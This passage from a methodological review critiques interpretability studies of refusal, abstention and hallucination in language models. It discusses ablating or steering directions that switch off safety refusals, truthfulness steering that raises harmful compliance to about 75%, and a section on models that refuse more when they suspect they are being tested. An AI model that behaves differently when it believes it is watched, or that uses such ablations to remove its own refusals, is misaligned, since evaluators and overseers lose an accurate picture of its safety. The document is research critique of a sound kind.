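The perturbations were also equal in size only at the point where Vardhan and Teja applied them. By the final layer, rotating the activations had moved them by 123.8 and changing their length had moved them by 38.9, a ratio of 3.18. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this partly explains the effect on loss. It does not explain why changing the length did more harm to agreement despite the smaller final displacement. Studies of refusal and abstention should report the size of each perturbation at both the point of intervention and the final layer, and its effect on ordinary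 text.

The result doesn't hold for every architecture. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which rescales its activations differently between layers, at small distances changing the length increased the loss about five times as much as rotation did. A researcher who studied only one of these models could easily mistake its response for a general property of language models.

### Many possible dissociations

A large table offers many chances to find a crossover by accident. With 10 interventions and 6 behaviours, there are 45 pairs of interventions and 15 pairs of behaviours, and so 675 possible crossovers. Suppose that all the interventions truly have the same effects. If the two behaviours use separate prompts and each difference has a 5% chance of appearing significant, the chance that both do so in opposite directions is

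0.05 × 0.05 × ½ = 0.00125

Even when a crossover requires two significant differences, the expected number of false crossovers per table is 675 × 0.00125, or about 0.8.

The usual Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, a study of brain disease and social knowledge, used a threshold of 0.0026 because it tested 19 patients individually (0.05/19). It made two comparisons for each patient, so correcting for all 38 would have required a threshold of 0.0013. Comparing every pair of 10 interventions on each of 6 behaviours takes 270 tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.0002. Choosing the important comparisons in advance, or retesting them on fresh prompts, avoids such a severe correction.

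Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, shows how misleading an isolated success can be. The study used features of small language models to predict recordings of people's brain activity. It then removed information about one aspect of language, such as how surprising each word was, and tested whether this harmed the matching predictions more than others. To measure this, Jia calculated

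specificity = drop in the matching score − average drop in the other scores

Only one of 300 tests for a double dissociation passed. If each test had a false-positive rate of 1%, about three would be expected to pass by chance. Jia did not count the one pass as evidence of a specific mechanism, because the original features had not predicted brain activity better than the controls did.

The average prediction scores before removal were 0.021, −0.0001 and −0.014 in the three main datasets, so there was hardly any successful prediction to disrupt. Removing information raised the highest of these averages from 0.021 to 0.055.

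A table without any dissociations is also hard to interpret unless the method could have found one. Jia therefore created artificial data containing a known signal and confirmed that it passed every test. A researcher studying refusal and abstention could similarly train a small network with a separate part for each behaviour and check that the procedure, including the correction for multiple tests, finds the crossover.

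## Refusal: one mechanism or several

The idea that refusal has a single mechanism comes largely from Arditi and colleagues, who could suppress or induce refusal in 13 chat models using one direction in each. Their 100 harmful test requests covered ten categories, including malware, harassment, fraud, disinformation and privacy. The result is therefore an association across many kinds of refusal, and later studies have tried to find dissociations between them.

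### What the single direction showed

One direction per model was enough to control refusal across this mixed set of requests, but other directions might do the same. Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions at many layers and token positions and kept the most effective one. They describe their result as an existence proof.

Their main results also pool the ten categories. If each category had ten requests, and ablation ended refusal in nine categories but had no effect in the tenth, the overall refusal rate would still fall from 100% to 10%. All ten categories also involve some kind of misuse, so the experiments could not show whether a model uses the same direction when it declines for other reasons. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

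### Many directions, perhaps one readout

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for more directions that control refusal. They found whole regions of them, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are orthogonal unit vectors and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. Every model they tested had cones with up to five dimensions. Adding dimensions made the weakest directions in a cone less effective, especially in smaller models.

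A cone does not by itself imply several mechanisms. Suppose that a model refuses whenever its activation x extends at least 2.5 units along a single direction w, which lies midway between b₁ and b₂:

w = (b₁ + b₂)/√2

For a harmful request, x = 4w, so the readout is 4. Ablating either b₁ or b₂ lowers it to 2, and ablating any direction between them lowers it further. The model stops refusing in each case, so these directions form a two-dimensional cone even though refusal depends only on the readout along w. If w lay midway between five basis vectors, ablating one of them would lower the readout only to 3.2, and the model would still refuse. A single readout could therefore also explain why the weakest directions lose their effect in larger cones.

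Orthogonal directions can still affect each other, as Wollschläger and colleagues confirmed in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating either of two orthogonal refusal directions reduced the activity along the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which an experimenter can check only by intervening. Two directions a and b meet it if, at every layer,

cos(x, b) = cos(x with a ablated, b)

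and the same holds with a and b exchanged.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that came close to meeting this condition, and ablating any one of them reduced refusal more than ablating a random vector did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together reduced refusal further, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the standard direction. The researchers conclude that refusal has multiple independent mechanisms.

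The single readout in the example could produce these results too. Ablating b₁ leaves the activation along b₂ unchanged, and ablating both lowers the readout from 4 to 0. Representational independence shows that two signals do not affect each other before the step that produces the refusal, but that one step may still combine them.

A dissociation also requires two behaviours, and these experiments measured only refusal of harmful requests in general. The case for separate mechanisms would be stronger if one direction mainly controlled refusals about weapons and another mainly controlled refusals about fraud. Gemma 2 2B showed a hint of such specialisation. Choosing the most effective of a few directions for each prompt reduced refusal more than choosing the best of the same number of randomly sampled responses under one direction. This advantage disappeared with larger numbers of directions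 and responses, when chance variation dominated. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised all their directions towards the same target responses, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Recognising harm and declining

Most refusal directions come from comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. The two groups differ both in harmfulness and in how the model responds, so the direction could represent either. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate them. Steering along a harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along a refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harmfulness. Models also encode harmfulness mainly at the last token of the instruction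 and refusal mainly at the tokens that follow it.

This is a single dissociation: refusal changes and the judgement of harm does not. It is consistent with the judgement feeding into refusal, and so is the earlier result that ablating OLMo's refusal direction hardly affected its moral judgement. A double dissociation would also require an intervention that changes the judgement and leaves refusal intact. Zhao and colleagues do report that a model may internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it, so the judgement does not fully determine the response.

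The prompt's wording may explain part of the effect, because one of the paper's tests explicitly asked the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". In a discussion of the paper, a reader asked what steering towards refusal would do without that instruction, and was told that the model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes still says something like "No". The refusal direction may therefore promote negative answers in general as well as refusals.

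Measurements in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also suggest that the usual direction mixes harm with refusal. The difference between the average activations for the two groups of prompts has two parts:

(harmful, refused) − (harmless, answered) = [(harmful, refused) − (harmless, refused)] + [(harmless, refused) − (harmless, answered)]

Only harmfulness differs in the first bracket, and only the response differs in the second. In the main data, the whole difference had a cosine of about 0.10 with the second bracket, so it mostly reflected harmfulness. The cosine was 0.39 when the researchers computed the whole difference from a separate dataset.

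Refusal plays a larger role in the difference between refused and answered harmful requests. This difference had a cosine of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the usual direction, depending on the data. However, the refused requests may also be more blatantly harmful than the answered ones, so even this comparison does not isolate refusal. *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and proposes training models to couple them more tightly.

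### Different reasons for declining

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares refusal directions for 11 categories of prompt. Some concern crime or hate speech, while others are incomplete or unanswerable, or ask for something a text model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95. Directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and the lowest was −0.06. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing information and the model's own limits.

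Yet adding any of these directions at high strength made Gemma decline almost everything. The paper compares this to a single control knob, but the similarity is partly a ceiling effect. At a strength of 60, the direction for crime made the model decline every harmless prompt, while the direction for incomplete requests made it decline only 47%. At 100, the figures were 100% and about 90%. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the results differ at moderate strengths and become nearly identical at high strength.

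A state-trace plot of these results would not settle whether refusal has one mechanism or several. The researchers tested 11 directions at four strengths, which gives 44 points. The refusal rate ranged from 20% to 100% for harmless prompts, but only from 89% to 100% for harmful ones. With the harmful-prompt rate on the horizontal axis, the points would form a nearly vertical strip, so a second variable would be hard to detect.

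The strengths are evidence of a shared later stage. Adding 30 units of a direction for general safety refusals made Gemma decline 59% of harmless prompts. The direction for incomplete requests has a cosine of only 0.127 with that direction. If this overlap were the only cause of its effect, Gemma would need about 236 units (30/0.127) of the incomplete-request direction to reach the same rate. Interpolating between the published strengths gives about 70. The incomplete-request direction must therefore affect the decision to decline by another route, which fits Son and colleagues' proposal that different reasons for declining lead to a common commitment to decline.

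Adding any of the 11 directions could make Gemma decline, but ablating any one of them removed at most 14% of its refusals on a test set drawn from all the categories. Each direction is therefore sufficient for refusal but hardly necessary, as one would expect if several signals could each trigger it.

The evidence that all the categories share a component is also less consistent than the paper's main summary suggests. In the summary, ablating a direction computed from a mixture of the categories removed 70% to 87% of refusals in three models. In the appendix, the averages over five evenly mixed samples of 33 prompts are only 35% to 46%, and in one model the results ranged from 17% to 64%. It is hard to treat this component as a fixed core of refusal when its apparent importance depends so heavily on the choice of prompts.

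Sparse-autoencoder features seem to give stronger support for a core, but the overlap between categories may be inflated. For each category, the researchers listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused prompts from answered ones, and nearly 900 features appeared in all 11 lists. Only about 91 features are active on a typical token at the middle layer they examined, so many of the 1,000 may rarely fire. If so, their presence in every list means little. Ten of the 11 categories also used the same pool of harmless prompts, which would make the lists more alike. Lists for unrelated kinds of prompt would show how much overlap to expect without a core.

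The directions differed most clearly in how the model declined. When steered along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, Gemma answered a question about stealing from an old lady by saying that it was an AI and not capable of theft. A judging model found that all 25 of Gemma's test responses under this direction cited the model's nature or inability to act. The effect was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where safety was the most common ground for declining under the corresponding direction (48% and 64%, respectively).

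These differences might reflect the prompts' topics rather than the reasons for declining, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to keep the topic but invite a different reason for declining. Safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities yielded a steering direction that raised the number of responses citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewritings of safety prompts had no such effect. The comparison was with the unsteered model, but steering with the direction from the original prompts would have been a better control because it would show what the rewriting changed.

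### Harmful requests and questions about the model

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* comes closest to showing a double dissociation between kinds of refusal. The study compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself in Gemma-2-9B. Ablating the layer 20 features for either kind of prompt mainly reduced refusals of that kind, as measured by keyword scores.

The study used 10 to 20 prompts per cell, and the reported percentages imply 20 in these cells. That is enough to establish a crossover. The model refused 11 of 20 harmful requests after ablation of the harmful-request features and 19 of 20 after ablation of the self-reference features (p = 0.008, treating them as separate samples). For self-reference questions, it refused 20 of 20 and 7 of 20, respectively (p < 0.0001). But the effect sizes are very uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for 11 of 20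 runs from about 34% to 74%.

The compliance scores don't show the crossover. Ablating the self-reference features raised compliance with self-reference questions by 0.20 points, and ablating the harmful-request features raised it by 0.05, which is not a clear difference. A study would need about 125 prompts to detect a true effect of 0.20 four times out of five, if responses varied as much as they did here. For now, the compliance scores show only that the harmful-request features matter more for harmful requests.

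Even a firm crossover would have at least two explanations. Gemma might have separate refusal mechanisms, or two detectors might feed one refusal stage. The paper favours separate mechanisms because the feature sets had different effects at different depths. At layer 9, ablating the self-reference features raised compliance by 0.35, while ablating the harmful-request features raised it by 0.05. At layer 20, the harmful-request features had the larger effect. But two detectors that feed the same stage can also operate at different depths, so this pattern does not favour either explanation.

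At layer 31, ablating the harmful-request features also raised compliance with self-reference questions, which fits a shared stage somewhat better. The leading features in this set respond to apologies and expressions of regret, which could reflect a shared stage or just shared wording. The effect on self-reference questions could also be chance, since its interval runs from 0.05 to 1.35 and it is one of a dozen such comparisons possible across three layers, two feature sets and two kinds of prompt.

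Another experiment separated the wording of refusals from the decision to refuse. The researchers added a direction for harmful requests while Gemma responded to ten questions about itself. Gemma still refused most of them, but phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests had a much smaller effect on wording, raising phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The list of safety phrases includes "I cannot provide", so part of the increase in safety phrases is a change from one stock refusal to another. Still, the direction for harmful requests influences the stated reason even when the decision stays the same.

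A transfer test could help decide between the two explanations. A researcher could ablate the harmful-request features at layer 20, then insert a later-layer state recorded when the model refused a self-reference question. If both kinds of refusal pass through the same stage at that later layer, refusal of the harmful request should return. A state from a self-reference question the model answered should not restore it.

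### Suspecting a test

Models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes state that a request may be a test. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness, and models refuse more often when they show it. If this awareness causes the refusals, a model could look safer in tests than it is in ordinary use. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, examined whether verbalised awareness and refusal share components.

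They ranked about 1.77 million neurons in each of several models by how much their activation differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then fixed the top-ranked neurons at their average activation in the rest of the reasoning. Fixing 5,000 neurons cut the share of responses that mention a test to at most 1.4%, from between 12.6% and 51.8% depending on the model and the set of prompts. In the model QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, especially when more neurons were fixed.

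The final answer depends on the written reasoning, so the absence of these remarks might itself have reduced refusal. Feng and colleagues therefore looked at questions on which QwQ-32B never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons still lowered refusal from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of random neurons in each layer lowered it only to 54.5%, so about 8 of the 10 points were specific to the chosen neurons. This control accounts well for the number and depth of the neurons, but it does not ensure that both interventions changed the model's activations by the same amount.

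Feng and colleagues next repeated the intervention while preserving whatever the neurons normally contributed along a refusal direction. If R₀ is the original refusal rate, R₁ the rate after the plain intervention and R₂ the rate when this contribution stays, then

R₁ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₂) + (R₂ − R₀)

The term R₁ − R₂ is the part of the change that passes through the refusal direction, and it made up 48% to 57% of the total. Cases where the original response mentioned a test accounted for only 4% to 10% of the total, with intervals that included zero, and cases where it didn't mention one accounted for the other 39% to 47%. Overlap with a refusal direction therefore explains much more here than in Li and colleagues' steering experiments, where most of the side effect remained without that overlap.

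The paper concludes that the same neurons carry both evaluation awareness and refusal. The evidence supports this more for the group than for individual neurons. One of the selected neurons promotes the words "test" and "testing", while another promotes "refuse" and "avoid". On a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, holding the top 1,000 neurons greatly reduced remarks about a test but hardly changed refusal. Refusal fell as more neurons were held, after the remarks had almost disappeared. The neurons that matter most for refusal may therefore be lower in the ranking, among those less specific to evaluation awareness. Holding only the neurons ranked from 1,001 to 30,000 would test this.

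The estimate also depends on how many refusal directions the model has. Feng and colleagues preserved only one in each layer and note that such directions do not capture everything that controls refusal. If QwQ-32B has several, as Wollschläger and colleagues found in other models, some of the remaining 39% to 47% may also come from a direct effect on refusal rather than from a weaker suspicion of being tested.

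## Hallucination, over-compliance and refusal

Gao and colleagues make the clearest published argument from an association to a common mechanism. They selected neurons whose activity predicts false answers, and found that amplifying these neurons made six models more compliant in four ways. They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one of its results. This conclusion holds only if the neurons cause false answers as well as predict them, which later studies tested directly.

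### Choosing the neurons

Gao and colleagues put questions from TriviaQA, a large general-knowledge quiz, to each model ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered falsely, without ever declining. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output:

contribution = (length of the vector the neuron adds) / (length of the vector the whole feedforward layer adds)

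They averaged this over the tokens that state the answer, such as a name. They then trained a classifier called a sparse probe to recognize false answers from these contributions. Training sets most of the probe's weights to zero, so it relies on very few neurons. Between 1 and 35 neurons in every 100,000 had positive weights. On new TriviaQA questions, the probe distinguished false from correct answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for a probe that used the same number of random neurons.

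The neurons that the probe uses might respond to unfamiliar names rather than to falsehood, because questions that a model always gets wrong tend to be about more obscure subjects than questions it always gets right. Comparing correct and false answers to the same question would remove this difference, but the selection excluded every question that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

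Another difficulty is that the measurement covers the moment when the model is already writing the false answer. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, describes features that become active only during or after a false statement, when intervening on them is too late to prevent the error. A neuron that reacts to an unlikely name would predict false answers just as well as one that helped produce it.

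The neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues suggest that ordinary text prediction already rewards fluent guessing. But base models have had no training in satisfying users either, so the neurons could be signaling unfamiliarity, which would explain this result at least as well as a tendency to comply.

### Four kinds of compliance

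Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. The table describes the four tests and includes a guess at how general damage to a model would affect each score.

| Test | What counts as compliance | Likely effect of general damage |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | answering a question about, say, cats' feathers without correcting it | more compliance, because the model notices fewer errors |
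| Misleading context | choosing the answer that a false passage supports | less compliance, because the model must understand the passage |
| User doubt | replacing a correct answer with a wrong one after the user questions it | more compliance, because answers become less stable |
| Harmful instructions | giving harmful information | unclear, because damage can weaken both refusals and useful answers |

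Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. The average slope was 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, compliance rose over the whole range by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

The paper describes a random-neuron control for the probe but not for these tests, so we don't know how much tripling the activations of other neurons that contribute as much would raise compliance. General damage to the model could explain much of the rise on the other tests, but it is unlikely to explain the rise in compliance with misleading passages, which it should have lowered.

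The tests also lack cases in which compliance is the right response, such as harmless requests, so they cannot show whether a model has become worse at judging when to comply or just more willing to comply. The test of user doubt similarly counts only changes from right to wrong, although a model that changes its answers more readily would also correct more of its mistakes when a user questions them. Following a misleading passage is not clearly a fault either, because the prompt asks the model to answer from that passage.

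In some models, compliance with false premises or harmful instructions dipped at intermediate factors, and in Gemma-3-4B, giving in to user doubt rose and then fell. If a single variable raised all four kinds of compliance, none should fall while another rises. Gao and colleagues think strong amplification may have produced activations unlike any that occurred in training.

Chance could explain the smaller dips. The harmful-instruction test has 390 prompts and samples each response at random. If we treat the responses at two factors as separate samples, the difference between their rates has a standard error of about 3.6 points near a rate of 50%, which is larger than the average rise per unit of the factor. The fall in Gemma-3-4B is harder to attribute to chance, but it came at high factors, where the text may have begun to break down. The curves are therefore poor evidence against a single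 variable. They are also poor evidence for one, because scaling one group of neurons produces a single line on a state-trace plot no matter how many mechanisms the group affects.

### Do the neurons cause hallucinations?

None of the four tests measures how often a model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026) measured this. The researchers selected neurons separately for each of six domains, including general knowledge, law and computer code, then scaled their activations while three models answered 200 new questions per domain. Setting the activations to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about 7 answers in 3,600. Tripling them lowered the rate by 0.0006. Scaling random neurons also had almost no effect.

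Two of the three models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were also among the six that Gao and colleagues tested. Together, the studies suggest a single dissociation in which scaling such neurons changes compliance but not factual accuracy. But each study selected its own neurons, so nobody has shown that the same intervention changes compliance and leaves accuracy unchanged. The simplest check would be to repeat the compliance tests and the factual questions with the same neurons and scaling factors.

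The null result also has limits. The study counted any answer that disagreed with the benchmark's label as a hallucination, including wrong choices in tasks such as judging whether a financial news item is positive. Such errors may not be fluent inventions. The models also always chose the most probable token, so the neurons could have shifted many probabilities without changing an answer. Measuring the log-probability of the correct answer would have been more sensitive.

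In the same study, probes transferred poorly between domains. Their average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random false answer a higher score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. One probe trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements. The researchers interpret such results as evidence of opposing mechanisms in different domains. A simpler possibility is that, in tasks with two possible answers, a probe learns which answer tends to be wrong. If a model's errors are mostly "yes" in one task and "no" in another, such a probe trained on the first task will do worse than chance on the second.

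Cavus, Sabu and colleagues reported better transfer between sets of short factual questions in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026). A probe trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. This is consistent with a signal that many factual questions share but classification tasks do not.

When nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B were suppressed, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.496 to 0.472 (McNemar's test, p < 0.001). The paper concludes that these neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. However, suppressing random neurons in the same layers also reduced accuracy, to 0.482, so most of the fall occurred without the selected neurons. The remaining difference is one percentage point, or five questions in 500. The significance test compared suppression of the selected neurons with the unmodified model, not with suppression of random neurons.

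The p-value may also overstate the evidence. The study ran 500 questions with five random seeds, and the reported spread in accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Different sets of 500 questions would typically vary by about 2 points, so the seeds probably reused the same questions. If the test pooled the runs, it counted each question up to five times. In MedGemma 4B, a related medical model, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8 points. Variation of that size could easily hide an effect of the selected neurons or be mistaken for one.

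### Why suppression might lower accuracy

Even if the neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them, as Cavus and colleagues did, would not necessarily raise accuracy. The model may decline to answer instead of guessing wrong, and their scorer counted both as errors. In the table below, the counts of correct answers match the reported accuracies for 500 questions, but the other numbers are invented.

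| Condition | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 248 | 232 | 20 |
| suppression, if the model becomes more cautious | 236 | 214 | 50 |
| suppression, if the model becomes less accurate | 236 | 244 | 20 |

Accuracy falls by the same amount in both cases, but false answers fall by 18 in one and rise by 12 in the other. The published accuracies therefore cannot show whether suppression reduced hallucination.

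The same scoring rule affected the choice of neurons. Cavus and colleagues labelled a question as hallucinated if none of the model's ten responses matched the right answer, so a question would get this label even if the model said every time that it did not know. Some of their neurons could therefore be associated with abstention. Gao and colleagues excluded such questions. They also tuned the number of neurons partly to keep TriviaQA performance high under suppression, which the later study did not do. That tuning would have favoured neurons whose suppression did little harm to accuracy.

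The neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected were also not unique. Of the 22 selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in magnitude with at least one unselected neuron. A sparse probe tends to select one neuron from a group of correlated neurons and leave out the rest, because they carry much the same information. When the researchers resampled the training data, the selections overlapped only moderately. When they used a probe that spreads its weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons.

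This redundancy could explain why suppression does so little. If five neurons carry the same signal and a researcher silences one, the other four still do. A fairer test of necessity would silence the whole group and compare the effect with that of silencing an equally large group of random neurons whose activations are just as correlated. Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for the null result from tripling the neurons, which should have strengthened the signal.

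### When greater truthfulness weakens refusal

*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* reports that steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards truthful answers made it comply with more harmful requests. If hallucination and harmful compliance had a common cause, reducing one should reduce the other, but here they moved in opposite directions.

The researchers trained a small addition to the model's weights on false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The addition writes along a single direction, which they used to steer the model. Steering with a negative strength pushes the model away from false answers. The table gives accuracy on TruthfulQA and, for two sets of harmful requests, the percentage of responses that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

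| Strength | Unsafe, AdvBench | Unsafe, StrongReject | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 14.4% |
| −2 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| −3 | 27.9% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| −5 | 74.8% | 66.5% | 26.1% |

Compared with no steering, steering at a strength of −5 raised the log-odds of an unsafe response to AdvBench by 5.9, but raised the log-odds of a correct answer, the intended effect, by only 0.7. The experiment did not include random vectors of the same size, so some of the loss of refusal could come from disturbing the model in general. Two earlier methods for making models more truthful also weakened refusal, so the result is less likely to depend on this particular vector.

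Both scores could rise because the model is more willing to answer. The paper's definition of truthfulness includes not withholding relevant information, and its main example is a question about race and crime that the original model refuses to answer. The paper presents as truthful a response that lists crime rates for six groups. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model almost certainly invented them and, by the definitions used here, replaced a refusal with a hallucination.

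The results are still hard to combine with the theory of Gao and colleagues. Both could be right if "truthfulness" in one study and "hallucination" in the other depend on different things, such as willingness to answer and resistance to false premises. The models also differ, though both studies include a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One test would be to apply both interventions to one model at several strengths and plot factual accuracy against refusal. If the interventions change the two behaviours in different combinations, over-compliance cannot be the only variable.

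### Do shared heads have one function?

To explain the trade-off, *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* looked for attention heads that matter for both behaviours. The researchers removed one head at a time and calculated

influence = (fall in log-probability of the false answer) − (fall in log-probability of the correct answer)

A positive value means that the head supports the false answer. They found refusal heads with a similar comparison between refusals and harmful responses, and report a notable overlap between the two sets.

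The method used to measure influence could have produced some of the overlap. In both cases, the prompt offered two responses labelled A and B and told the model to reply with a single letter. Attention heads that match a letter to an option would affect both results, whatever the options were about. The 157 harmful prompts were also limited to those where steering towards truthfulness had already broken the model's refusal. This selection favours components that the steering affects, and the same steering also changes hallucination.

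The size of the overlap also needs a baseline. The model has 1,024 attention heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about 10. Li and Subramani's results suggest that an unrelated task would give a better baseline. Researchers could use the same A-or-B format for a task such as choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, then count how many of the heads identified for that task also appear in the refusal set.

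When the researchers ablated the 20 top overlapping heads, the model complied with many more harmful requests. This is evidence that the heads matter for refusal, though ablating 20 other heads would have been a useful control. The paper does not report how ablating the overlapping heads affected answers to factual questions, so the table of interventions and behaviours lacks a result that the claim of a shared function needs.

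The paper's remedy suggests the heads carry separable information about refusal and hallucination. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the heads' output that were associated with refusal but not hallucination. They then fine-tuned the model on common-sense questions while blocking updates along those features. With 10% harmful examples mixed into the training data, the tuned model gave unsafe responses to 4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 40% when they instead blocked updates along 100 random features per layer. Accuracy on the common-sense task was about 82% in both cases.

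Protecting refusal in these heads therefore does not prevent the model from learning the task. This suggests that the two behaviours share a location rather than a function, but the evidence is indirect because the tuning did not aim to reduce hallucination. A direct test would steer the model towards truthfulness while holding the refusal features at their normal values. If accuracy still rose and refusal remained intact, the two behaviours would use different information from the same heads.

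### Features for known and unknown entities

A different line of research looks for the step at which a model recognises what it knows. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each sparse-autoencoder feature, they calculated

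separation = (proportion of known entities that activate it) − (proportion of unknown entities that activate it)

and the reverse for features that respond to unknown entities. They chose the features whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest. One such feature responds to real names such as LeBron James, and another to invented ones such as Wilson Brown, a fictional basketball player.

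Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation, which is large enough to disturb other processing. But removing the same direction from the model's weights greatly reduced abstention. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction contributes to abstention in the unmodified model. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly overall, though in one case it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

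The features also affect recall. Some attention heads in later layers normally copy facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the entity, even a famous one, while strengthening the known-entity feature made them attend more. Declining and failing to recall a fact could be parallel effects of one signal, or the model could decline because recall has failed. One test would be to strengthen the unknown-entity feature while holding the heads' attention at its normal level. If the model still declined, the feature would have to affect declining in some way that doesn't depend on reducing these heads' attention.

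These experiments connect abstention with hallucination but did not include harmful requests. The features might feed into a general step for declining, as Son and colleagues propose, or into one that applies only when the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports steering Qwen3-1.7B away from declining on 30 questions it had declined and 30 it had answered correctly. At the strongest setting in that direction, the model gave false answers to 77% of the questions it had declined, but still answered 93% of the others correctly. This is a single dissociation between declining and recalling facts, and it fits the idea that some hallucinations result from a failure to abstain.

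A search through 32,768 features of the same model found several associated with declining but none that marked false answers in general. The features most associated with false answers concerned topics and phrasing. This is some evidence against a dedicated hallucination mechanism, but the features accounted for only about half of the variation in the activations, so the search could have missed one.

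The steering direction probably acts much later than the entity features. Starting the model's response with the usual opening of an abstention, without changing any activation, made it decline about as often as steering did. The direction therefore seems to work by selecting the first words of the response. The entity features act in middle layers, while the model is still processing the name. Interventions on the two could both reduce abstention by acting on different steps.

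### Detection without control

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the direction that best detects a behaviour also controls it. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and matching questions about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a classifier separated the two perfectly (AUROC 1.000), yet the model still invented answers to about 70% of the questions about fictional entities.

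The invented names in this test were obviously unfamiliar, so the classifier may have detected strange names more than missing knowledge. The length of a name's vector before any layer had processed it already separated the groups with 83% accuracy. However, one attention head also distinguished obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, which suggests the model has some graded measure of familiarity.

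The average difference in activation between invented and real entities gave a perfect detector, but adding that difference to the model's activations made it decline less often. Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature that detects invented names, by up to 50 times, did not change how often the model abstained. A different detection direction, built from words that often begin cautious answers, reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The evidence for failed control is therefore strong for some detection directions and weak for others.

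The feature that failed was in layer 22 of 26, whereas Ferrando and colleagues found their best features in the middle layers and could make the same model decline almost every question. By layer 22, the model may already have used its knowledge of whether the name is familiar, and a signal can remain readable after it has stopped influencing the response. The failure at a late layer is therefore compatible with successful control at earlier layers.

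Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between detection and control. They built each direction from the vectors that the model's output stage assigns to words:

- Detection: the average for "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This", minus the average for "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1".
- Control: the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", minus the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

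The cosine between the directions was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. The paper treats this small, consistent value as a signature of the gap between detecting and acting. But the lists have three words in common. "I" has a positive sign in both directions and "The" a negative sign in both, while "It" has opposite signs. If every word's vector had length 1 and was orthogonal to the others, the cosine would be

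(1/5)(1/4)(1 + 1 − 1) / √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.05/0.447 ≈ 0.11

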